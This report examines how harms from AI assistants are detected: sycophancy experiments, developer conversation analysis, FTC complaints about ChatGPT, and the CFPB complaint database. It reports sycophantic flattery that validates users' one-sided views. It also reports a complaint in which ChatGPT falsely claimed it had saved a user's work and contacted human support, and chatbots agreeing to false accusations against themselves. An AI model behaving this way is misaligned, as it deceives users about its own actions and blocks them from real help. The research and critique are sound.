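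The other two experiments used imagined disputes and found larger effects. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering advice.

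The main weakness is that the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval. Some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic, in which case flattery has a smaller effect than it seems. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral answers as approval. All the participants were in the United States, and the experiments measured what they intended to do, not whether they later made peace.

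*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, since blame and willingness to apologise differ, but it makes it more likely that the choice of comparison explains part of their result.

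In a longer study by the same team, participants discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Hardly anyone could notice so small a change in themselves, let alone trace it to an assistant. In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging assistants without being told which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one.

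People can recognise flattery in some settings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated prepared answers to set scenarios about conflicts at work and in private life, and perceived more sycophancy as the answers became more flattering. But rating such answers is easier than judging praise for one's own behaviour.

Warnings do not solve the problem either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering model about their own conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the model, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment cannot confirm the original effect because everyone talked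 to the flattering model, but it suggests that users could report sycophancy and still be influenced by it. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science*, accepted that Cheng and colleagues had established a causal link.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI had already published figures from its own users' conversations. Besides the 0.07 percent of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it estimated that 0.15 percent showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* also gives an estimate of 0.15 percent for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

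OpenAI's 0.07 percent and Anthropic's 0.076 percent for severe potential for distorted beliefs can't show whose assistant is safer, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT told them, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's behaviour might mislead someone. The result also depends heavily on the unit counted. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in only 0.01 percent of messages, a seventh of the share for users.

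OpenAI published its estimates together with a correction. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent in tests of conversations about psychosis. OpenAI also changed its Model Spec to say that ChatGPT should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to mental distress.

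OpenAI made the correction after months of press coverage of deaths and breakdowns, so the statistics were not its only reason to act. Sharma and colleagues studied less visible harms, and their paper ended by proposing further research rather than changes to Claude. For example, they suggested investigating ways to train models on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction.

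### Who decides what to look for

Conversation analysis lets a developer do two things that most complaint systems can't. The developer can estimate how common a harm is, because it knows how many conversations it searched, and it can find harm that users never noticed. It can also see what the assistant did, so a finding that Claude often agrees too readily with claims about other people's motives gives engineers a specific behaviour to change.

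But the developer decides which harms to look for. In an earlier study that also used Clio, Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought advice, counselling or companionship. Users' mood usually improved during these conversations, which the company took as a sign that Claude did not reinforce negative patterns. Yet mood may also improve when Claude reinforces a one-sided view, such as that a quarrel is entirely the user's sister's fault. Sharma and colleagues used the same tool to look for distorted judgment and reached a more worrying conclusion.

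The developer also decides what to publish. Outsiders cannot examine the conversations behind Anthropic's figures or OpenAI's. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and classifier prompts, so another developer could run the same analysis on its own assistant. But this does not give any outside body the power to make a developer run the analysis or publish the results, and a company whose users prefer the harmful behaviour has a commercial reason not to look for it.

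Clio keeps human reviewers away from the raw text, but software still assesses intimate conversations, including those of people who never chose to send feedback. These privacy protections limit what researchers can learn. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so they could not see whether a user came back a week later with regrets, or whether mild flattery had accumulated over months. They also found that Clio's summaries did not always match the underlying conversations.

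The study might still miss the user who asks Claude about a quarrel with a sister. Under its definitions, an assistant distorts the user's moral judgment if it delivers a confident verdict on the sister's character, but not if it merely validates the user's own judgment. In one example from the definitions, a user who asks over eight messages whether they were wrong or selfish in a dispute about their sister's wedding counts as a moderate case. Someone who asks once and gets a flattering answer would probably count as mild or not at all, and the study's main comparisons leave out mild cases. A developer could lower the threshold to find such answers, but it would then have to separate unfair verdicts from fair ones after hearing only one side of the quarrel.

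The mistake about the 30-dollar refund is even harder to find this way. The definitions exclude simple task failures such as wrong calculations, and the model that rates the conversations is instructed not to research every claim exhaustively. It would need the shop's real deadline to detect that Claude had given the wrong one. A customer who later discovers the mistake could include the real deadline in a complaint.

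## Complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission

An American who loses money because of an assistant's bad advice can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection law. The complaint goes into the Consumer Sentinel database, which investigators use to decide whom to pursue. But very few people have complained to the FTC about ChatGPT, and many of those who did wrote about their subscriptions rather than its answers.

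### Who can read the complaints

The FTC takes reports by phone and online, but many of the complaints in Sentinel come from government agencies and from private organisations such as the Better Business Bureau, which handles disputes between customers and companies. Complaints that people outside the United States file at econsumer.gov also go into Sentinel, according to *How We Use and Share Your Data*. The FTC says consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losses of $15.9 billion.

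The FTC gives any federal, state or local law enforcement agency, and some foreign ones, free access to its complaint database. Its membership agreement requires them to keep the information confidential and share it only with their own staff and contractors, and with other investigators bound by the same rules. OpenAI therefore cannot look up complaints about ChatGPT, and a state investigator who finds a useful one may not pass it on to the company. The FTC publishes yearly statistics, but journalists have to request individual complaints under the Freedom of Information Act.

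The FTC does not respond to each complaint. Its spokesperson, Juliana Henderson, said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency uses complaints to help target investigations and to warn the public about trends in fraud. These uses suit a database meant for catching fraud, but they are less helpful to a developer whose product has made an unintentional error, since the error may not break any law and the developer never sees the complaint.

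### What people complained about

Two news outlets obtained complaints about AI companies. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reports that the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly the year to summer 2025. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The two sets may overlap, so their totals cannot be added, and neither outlet could verify the complainants' claims.

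In the documents FedScoop published, the largest group of complaints about OpenAI concerned subscriptions. People could not find a way to cancel, were still charged after cancelling, or discovered limits on plans they thought were unlimited. Others wrote about lost files, privacy or the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some had lost money to fraudsters, either by paying for fake versions of ChatGPT or by buying worthless cryptocurrency from people pretending to represent xAI.

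Fewer complaints were about bad advice. Gizmodo mentions one about instructions for feeding a puppy that made the dog sick, and another about instructions for cleaning a washing machine that left someone with burning skin. In FedScoop's documents, a customer who had bought ChatGPT Plus for legal work complained that it invented court cases. Another said that following its instructions had wiped their external drives. All four people could tell that something had gone wrong, three of them without checking whether the advice was true.

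Some complaints described much more serious harm. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia had stayed awake for more than 24 hours, believing assassins were after them.

One complaint came fairly close to describing sycophancy. The user objected that ChatGPT framed its answers to influence people's emotions and reinforced their existing biases, and included a sample exchange. The user had already sent the complaint to OpenAI, whose support staff reportedly attributed the problem to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. But the complaint was about the manner of the answers, and a model that never made anything up could still have that problem.

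Complaints about small losses do reach Sentinel. One person wanted $21 back from OpenAI because they could not upload images, and another objected to an automatic charge of $19.98 from Anthropic. But a charge appears on a card statement with the amount and usually the company's name, so the customer can easily notice the loss and tell where it came from. Someone who misses a $30 refund because of wrong advice sees no such entry.

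The documents also include complaints that could have prompted a correction. At least six, some possibly from the same person, were about unintended charges for a year's subscription to Claude. One customer blamed a mistranslation in the Japanese version of the subscription page and the lack of a final confirmation screen, both of which a designer could check. A single complaint like this could be a customer's own mistake, but six suggest that the page was confusing. Several of these customers had also written to Anthropic, so the company may have had the same evidence without Sentinel.

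### Copied complaints and false confessions

Complaints are hard to count because they are not always independent. Four complaints about the removal of GPT-4o are titled "Cross-Border Consumer Protection Demand" and make nearly the same requests, including 30 days' notice before OpenAI withdraws a model and a transition period of at least 12 months. One writer forgot to replace the word "Country" in the template. All four writers may have been genuinely upset, but their complaints are evidence of an organised campaign as well as of four separate experiences.

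Some people also seem to have used an assistant to write their complaint. One begins "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", which looks like the opening of a chatbot's reply. This help could encourage more people to report, especially those who find official forms difficult. But several of the longer complaints cite many laws while giving few details of what the user asked or how the assistant replied, which a developer needs to know.

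Many complainants cite ChatGPT's confessions as evidence. One wrote that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings. Another claimed more than $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT had supposedly acknowledged. These confessions prove very little, because an assistant that agrees too readily with its users may also agree when they accuse it of wrongdoing. An investigator would need the company's records to establish what happened.

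### When users could not reach OpenAI

A complaint to the government is often a last resort. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, describes the steps a fraud victim typically takes: realising that they are a victim, deciding whether to complain to the company, and then, if the company does not solve the problem, deciding whether to complain to the authorities. Customers whom the company satisfies do not reach Sentinel, so the complaints there partly reflect how well a company deals with its customers, as well as how good its product is.

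Many people who complained about OpenAI wrote that they had tried to contact the company first. A subscriber paying $200 a month counted more than 50 promises that a supervisor or director would follow up. Another reported that the Better Business Bureau had closed a complaint as unanswered. The mother in Utah could not find a telephone number. ChatGPT's feedback buttons would not have helped her much, since a thumbs-down cannot convey that a user is ill and has been told to stop his medication.

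In one case, ChatGPT itself seems to have kept a user from reporting a problem. A user in Pennsylvania with a serious medical condition asked it to save many hours of writing. According to the complaint, which Gizmodo published, ChatGPT replied that it had saved the work, had passed the problem to human support and was contacting them every hour. None of this was true. The user believed they had already reported the problem and waited for help, but nobody at OpenAI had been asked to give it. A developer can fix this fault by making sure its assistant never falsely claims to have sent a report, and by giving users a real way to send one.

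### How few victims complain

Measured complaint rates are available for fraud, but not for bad advice from AI. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45 percent of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty percent had complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12 percent to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Fewer than 3 percent had complained to any government body, mostly to local police or a local consumer agency. In total, 4.8 percent had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau.

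People were most likely to complain about the losses that were easiest to recognise. Among those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61 percent complained to someone. Around 20 percent of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to the government or the Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Raval suggests this is because supplements are credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Buyers may blame themselves if they lose no weight and credit the product if they do. Much of an assistant's advice has the same problem, because people ask for advice on matters they cannot easily judge.

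Surveys depend on victims knowing they are victims and remembering what they did. Raval, an economist at the FTC, avoided this in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018) by comparing complaints in Sentinel with companies' own customer records from nine completed legal cases. Those records showed who had lost money.

| Case | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
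| Undisclosed company | $40–90 | 12.3 million | 0.35 |
| Ideal (payday loan applications) | $30–40 | 2.0 million | 0.70 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | $90 | 681,000 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | $60 | 304,000 | 3.5 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | $110 | 70,000 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunities) | $2,200 | 11,400 | 28.3 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | $1,600–8,000 | 6,700 | 28.8 |
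| PHLG (money transfers to impostors) | $500 | 2,600 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunity) | $2,800 | 1,800 | 143.8 |

There were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims in the five cases with losses of roughly $30 to $110, and between 28 and 144 per 1,000 in the four with losses of about $500 or more. The frauds differed in other ways, so the size of the loss may not explain the whole gap, but a larger loss gives people more reason to spend an hour on a complaint.

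The Ideal case is close in size to the invented refund example, in which 100,000 people lose 30 dollars each. At Ideal's rate, 70 of them would complain. The full range of rates for small losses gives between 35 and 730 complaints, so the earlier figure of 100 reports is realistic for fraud but probably too high for an assistant's mistake. Ideal's victims lost money to a company that investigators could name, whereas people who miss a refund may never suspect the assistant. Raval also included only cases with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out fraud that hardly anybody reported.

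### Why 93 complaints do not give a harm rate

Gizmodo put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million, which works out at one complaint a year for every 7.5 million of them. This ratio does not show how often ChatGPT harms people, mainly because nobody knows what share of those harmed complained. The users also live all over the world, while most people who complain to the FTC are likely to be American. Some of the 93 complaints were about fake websites rather than OpenAI's product.

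If people harmed by ChatGPT complained as often as the victims in Raval's five small-loss fraud cases, 93 complaints could represent from about 13,000 to 266,000 people, depending on which case's complaint rate is used. The true number could easily lie outside that range, because how people react to fraud is a poor guide to how they react to an AI assistant.

The measure of exposure also has to match the harm. For the refund error, it is the number of people who asked about refund deadlines, which only the developer can estimate. An investigator with access only to Sentinel could not tell whether a rise in complaints came from more errors or more questions.

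### Whose losses go unreported

People who complain also differ from those who do not. Raval found that the number of complaints per victim fell by 61 percent as the black share of an area's population rose from zero to 100 percent, and by 43 percent for the same rise in the Hispanic share. These estimates adjust for characteristics such as income and education, but they compare postal areas and do not directly show how individuals behave.

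Raval favours the explanation that people in these areas complain less because those who feel excluded from society are less willing to do something that mostly benefits strangers. They may also be less likely to know where to complain, but he found similar gaps among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and so had a strong incentive to find out. He doubts that distrust of government is the main reason, since complaints to the privately run Better Business Bureau show the same pattern. Anderson's survey gives less support for a racial gap. Latinos complained less often, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant. More educated people complained more.

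Raw complaint numbers can be seriously misleading. Across all the complaints in Sentinel, heavily black areas have only a slightly higher complaint rate than areas with few black residents. After Raval adjusted for how likely victims were to complain, the estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high in the heavily black areas. He suggests giving complaints from majority-black areas about twice the weight of those from a typical area. The FTC has long known about the general problem, and designed one of Anderson's fraud surveys partly to test whether Sentinel complaints were representative.

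The same bias could hide a fault in an AI assistant that affects some groups more than others. For example, an assistant might get refund deadlines wrong mainly when people ask in Spanish. If Spanish speakers are also less likely to complain, the FTC might see only a few complaints about errors in English and miss the larger problem. Giving Spanish speakers' complaints more weight would not help if they sent none.

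### What the FTC and the states did

The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023. FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* reports that the agency was examining whether the company had put people's reputations and data at risk. The FTC demanded OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' accuracy, its warnings about their limitations, and any research into how well consumers understood them. This information is relevant to small harms as well as large ones, because a company that exaggerates its assistant's accuracy may lead people to rely on wrong advice. The investigation was still under way two years later, according to Claims Journal (2025).

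In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they limited harm to users, particularly children. The orders were part of an industry study. Such studies can take years to produce a report, although Claims Journal notes that the FTC can use what it learns to open investigations.

The FTC went further in October 2026 and sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Curi's source as saying that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify.

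It is unclear whether complaints in Sentinel played any part in this. When FedScoop asked about the complaints it had obtained, Henderson did not say whether the FTC was using them to investigate any AI company. The 2026 subpoenas followed a series of AI safety incidents that had attracted attention independently of Sentinel. The FTC could still use complaints to decide what to ask for, and a complaint about a misleading advertisement would fit its legal powers better than one about poor advice.

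States can also enforce their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in separate courts on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the eight states allege ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped people harm themselves or plan violent attacks. These alleged harms are far more serious than a lost refund. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits came after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That settlement gives states reason to think such cases can succeed.

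Yet the states' argument could matter for smaller harms too. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. An overly agreeable ChatGPT could also tell a user that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault. If the suits made OpenAI reduce flattery in general, people with ordinary quarrels would benefit even though none of them had complained.

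A narrower remedy is also possible. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to its protections for younger users, parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months before the eight states sued. These measures may protect vulnerable people, but they would not help an adult get a fairer answer about a quarrel or the right deadline for a refund.

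### Whether a state hotline would help

State attorneys general, who bring these suits, could also run a hotline for people harmed by AI assistants. It would have helped the mother in Utah, who wanted to speak to someone and was reporting on behalf of another person. Trained staff could ask which assistant the caller had used, when, and whether they still had the conversation. The answers would make it easier to trace the harm to a model version. The attorney general could then investigate a pattern, or threaten to sue if the developer ignored it.

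The hard part would be getting people to complain. In Anderson's surveys, fewer than 1 percent of fraud victims had complained to a state authority, such as an attorney general, or to a federal agency. Making reporting easier can help, but mostly with people who already intend to report. After the FTC redesigned its complaint website, completed online complaints rose by 28 percent in a month because more visitors finished the form, but the number of visitors did not increase. A rise of that size would turn 100 reports of the refund error into 128, but an easier form would not produce reports from people who had not noticed a harm.

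Separate hotlines in every state could also hide a pattern. If 100 complaints about refund deadlines were spread evenly across 50 states, each office would receive two, and its staff would probably treat them as isolated mistakes. The states would need to describe faults in the same way and pool their reports. They could pool them through Sentinel, but its confidentiality rules would keep the results from developers. A hotline would be more likely to lead to corrections if it sent each report to the company, with the caller's permission, and required a reply, as the federal complaint system for banks was designed to do.

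## The US database of complaints about banks and lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency that protects customers of banks, lenders and other financial companies. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis, and it began taking complaints in 2011. Unlike the FTC, which shares Sentinel complaints only with investigators, the CFPB sends each complaint to the company, sets a deadline for the reply and records the outcome. Its system is therefore the most developed model for a complaint database about AI assistants. Its history also shows that companies can answer nearly every complaint on time but correct very little, unless customers or regulators penalize them for ignoring the problem.

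### How the CFPB handles a complaint

Suppose a bank charges a customer an unexpected $30 fee and refuses to refund it. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), which covers 2025, describes what happens if the customer complains:

1. The customer chooses the product (here, a bank account) and the type of problem, and describes in their own words what happened. This description is the complaint's narrative.
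2. The CFPB decides where the complaint should go. In 2025 it sent 90 percent of complaints to companies, usually within a day. It referred 3 percent to other agencies and found that it could not act on the rest.
3. The bank has 15 days to reply. If it needs longer, it must explain why and give a final answer within 60 days.
4. The bank writes to the customer and the CFPB, and labels its reply as monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as correcting an account) or an explanation only. It can also return the complaint, for instance if it suspects fraud or has no record of the customer.
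5. The CFPB adds the complaint to its public database, with the date, location, product, problem, company and type of reply, and whether the reply was on time. Until August 2026 it also published the narrative if the customer agreed.

Companies met the deadline for 99.6 percent of complaints in 2025 but missed it for 31 percent of those about student loans. Customers' chances of getting anything depended heavily on the product they complained about.

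| Product | Complaints | Monetary relief | Non-monetary relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | 5.8 million | under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Debt collection | 387,000 | under 1% | 23% | 66% |
| Credit cards | 114,000 | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Bank accounts | 104,000 | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Mortgages | 30,000 | 2% | 3% | 91% |

Companies reported paying $105 million in total, a figure the CFPB has not verified. For someone who has lost $30, filing a complaint with a one-in-ten chance of getting money back is much better than suing. But the labels record only what the company did for the person who complained, so a bank that refunds one customer's fee and keeps charging it to everyone else can still report monetary relief.

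### What happened when complaints became public

In March 2013 the CFPB published almost 45,000 mortgage complaints. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, tested whether banks lost business as a result. They divided each bank's complaints in a county by the number of mortgages it had issued there in 2011. Allowing for changes in local demand, they compared how applications to the same bank changed in counties where this ratio was high and in counties where it was low.

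Applications fell by 10.5 percent for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary) by which a bank's complaint rate was higher. The fall first appeared in 2014, the year after the complaints were published. The complaints were about mortgages, and lending to small businesses showed no such pattern, so a local downturn is unlikely to explain the fall.

Publication also seems to have affected the banks. After a month with unusually many complaints, the number of complaints about a bank tends to return to normal anyway, but it did so faster once the complaints were public. Dou and Roh conclude that banks improved their service, and mention anecdotes of banks tying executives' bonuses to how well they handled complaints. Part of the change could have happened because a bank with fewer applicants has fewer new customers to complain. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds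 CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*, Dou and three other researchers found that rival banks raised their approval rates most in places with many complaints about the banks in the database.

A similar database of complaints about AI assistants might put less pressure on developers. People choose a mortgage carefully, and comparison sites can help them. NerdWallet, for example, rated lenders partly on complaints as a share of loans issued. Someone who asks a free assistant about a refund is unlikely to check its complaint record first. The US database also had a stronger effect where more people had finished high school, and minority applicants reacted less to complaints that probably reflected real wrongdoing.

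The study provides little evidence about the value of publishing narratives, because its data end in 2015 and the CFPB adopted its policy of publishing them only in March of that year. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the other information in the database, such as the number of complaints about each bank.

### Whether complaints led to enforcement

Dai and colleagues are more critical of the CFPB's system. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. They blame the system's focus on resolving complaints one at a time, and note that several academic studies have found worrying trends by analysing the same complaints together.

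The CFPB's treatment of the three big credit bureaus suggests that this judgment is too harsh. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion compile records of people's borrowing that lenders, landlords and employers use to judge applicants. By 2015 they were the companies people complained about most. In January 2022 the CFPB published an analysis of how they had answered complaints, and it showed a decline that no single complaint could have revealed. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB: Complaint Response Worsens At Big 3 Credit Bureaus* (2022) reports that the bureaus gave relief for nearly 25 percent of certain complaints in 2019 but under 2 percent in 2021.

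The CFPB issued guidance the same year on what it called "shoddy investigation practices", and ProPublica (2026) found that relief rates rose over the next few years. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian over its handling of disputed credit records. It also settled with Equifax, which agreed to pay $15 million and reform how it investigated disputes. These cases concerned much the same fault as the 2022 analysis, but complaints may not have prompted them. The CFPB also inspects companies directly, and the Equifax settlement did not specifically mention the company's answers to CFPB complaints.

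Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints relative to their lending faced more frequent CFPB enforcement, and larger settlements, over the next five years. A badly run bank might attract both complaints and enforcement even if the complaints didn't lead to the enforcement. But the CFPB says it uses complaints to decide which problems to tackle first, so they probably did influence its enforcement, although nobody has shown that they were the deciding factor in any particular case.

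### When companies reply but give no relief

The Trump administration's changes to the CFPB were an unplanned test of what makes companies act on complaints. In February 2025 Russell Vought became the agency's acting director and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The agency froze investigations, dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion and tried to dismiss most of its staff, but kept sending complaints to companies.

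ProPublica found that the credit bureau Experian gave relief in nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 but fewer than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax, whose settlement put it under a legally binding order for five years, showed no similar decline.

The companies blamed illegitimate complaints. Experian said it investigated all legitimate ones, and TransUnion said it had changed how it handled complaints from third parties. Many illegitimate complaints could lower relief rates, but they would probably have affected Equifax too. Part of the gap may be due to labelling, because the CFPB later found that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. Across the three companies, the number of complaints closed with such relief rose from 1.3 million to 2.1 million, while Experian's rate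 fell sharply.

Even so, the contrast suggests that a duty to reply achieves little without a regulator backing it. Companies answered 99.9 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2025, and Experian could satisfy that duty by sending an explanation. A Colorado accountant complained about her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. All three companies replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent.

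Journalists could calculate and compare the relief rates themselves because the CFPB published each company's replies. Senators then used the figures to question the companies. If an AI developer's replies were secret, nobody outside the company and the agency would notice a similar decline.

### Why complaints doubled in 2025

The CFPB received 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Complaints about credit reports made up 88 percent of the 2025 total. The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025.

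The CFPB and the credit bureaus mainly blame credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. Removing an entry can raise a customer's credit score even when the entry is accurate, so a firm has good reason to send the same challenge many times. The CFPB also blames social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools that act for users. In its report, the CFPB says AI lets "bad actors" flood the system with duplicates and false complaints.

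Consumer groups see the rise in complaints mainly as evidence of bad credit reports. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren cite a Consumer Reports study in which 27 percent of participants found errors serious enough to affect their creditworthiness. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) gives two other possible reasons: more people have heard of the CFPB, and people on tight budgets can't afford to overlook a wrongful charge.

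Both sides may be partly right, and the available figures do not show how many complaints are false. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025, roughly 8 percent of those they received, because they suspected fraud. But a single credit bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns. Unless fraudsters were targeting that company almost exclusively, the number reflects how it judges complaints more than how much fraud there is. The CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the credit bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss genuine complaints.

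### Complaints written with AI

AI assistants make both genuine and false complaints easier to write. Few people would spend an hour complaining about $30, but some might if an assistant could do it in two minutes, which could raise the reporting rate for small losses. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), which uses CFPB complaints to predict who will get money back, cites research by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the wording of these complaints is measurably different.

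Using AI assistants to write complaints also makes each complaint weaker evidence. A long, detailed complaint used to suggest that someone cared enough to write it, but an assistant can produce one from a single sentence. Investigators could once spot many copied complaints by their identical wording. Now a credit repair firm can have an assistant phrase the same complaint in thousands of ways, while two strangers with separate problems may send in similar text because they used the same assistant. Checkable details, such as the date of a payment, have become more useful than a convincing story. If false complaints arrive faster than staff can check them, staff can miss a real pattern.

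British experience suggests that well-meaning people can cause some of these problems too. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which decides disputes between customers and financial firms, described them in its response to the Mills Review, an official inquiry into AI's long-term effects on personal finance. It estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of responses to its initial assessments, which are caseworkers' first views of who is right. The figure does not cover all complaints, and people who respond may often be those who disagree with the assessment, who may be especially likely to use AI.

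The Ombudsman recognised that AI helps people organise their complaints and overcome language barriers. But some submissions cited laws and earlier decisions that did not exist, and staff had to check the citations. Paid representatives, who can take up to 30 percent of any compensation, had sometimes responded to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that other British public bodies were struggling with more complaints, and longer ones.

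The Financial Ombudsman Service also found that in some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI took more entrenched positions and were more likely to demand a final decision. This may be because stubborn people use AI more. It could also be that an assistant that tells users they are right in family quarrels does the same in disputes with a bank, then helps them write to the Ombudsman. Sycophancy would then increase the number of complaints without prompting any about sycophancy itself.

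### New obstacles to complaining

On 27 January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, asked the CFPB to make people contact a credit bureau before complaining. Eight days later the CFPB added three pages of notices to its complaint form, telling people they must first dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait until the dispute ends or 45 days pass. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* (2026), the notices appear before complaints of every kind, so even someone complaining about a $30 bank fee has to click through them.

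In June, the CFPB also began requiring people who create an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It gave companies a new manual on labeling their replies, and said it was considering a way for them to return complaints from users who appeared to be abusing the system.

The industry argues that the law already has a procedure for correcting credit reports and that credit repair firms are using the CFPB to bypass it. In American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, a bankers' trade group complains of a growing number of boilerplate submissions. False complaints do take staff away from genuine ones, and requiring a phone number should make it harder to file thousands of complaints in other people's names.

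The U.S. Senate letter says that no law requires people to contact a credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. It also warns that the phone requirement may exclude some elderly, homeless and disabled people, and could hinder advisers who file complaints for their clients. In 88 percent of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. That figure is disputed because the credit bureaus' records show a different rate. If it is roughly right, the notices tell most people to do something they have already done, and may persuade some to give up.

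### Why the CFPB stopped publishing narratives

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing customers' narratives and the charts that showed trends in complaints. It said that the narratives are one-sided, that it cannot verify them, that the people who write them are not representative, and that what they describe is not always illegal. It concluded that publishing them misled consumers and needlessly damaged companies' reputations. The CFPB still collects complaints, sends them to companies and shares them with other agencies. It has moved the narratives it had already published to another part of its website.

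Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, answers each of these points. The database let companies publish their side next to the customer's. A narrative appeared only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer, which is more than many review sites do. The CFPB had never claimed that the complaints were representative or that each described a crime. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG argues that companies fix problems because complaints are public.

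The CFPB is right that confirming a customer's identity does not confirm their story. But its objection that complaints are unrepresentative applies just as much to the counts it still publishes. That objection is also a weak reason to remove the narratives, which are mainly useful for showing what went wrong. A count might show 500 complaints about a bank's fees, while the narratives might show that most began with the same confusing letter. Jacobs (2026) writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* that people's accounts of their frustration often pointed to larger trends, and that narratives had repeatedly helped ProPublica's investigations.

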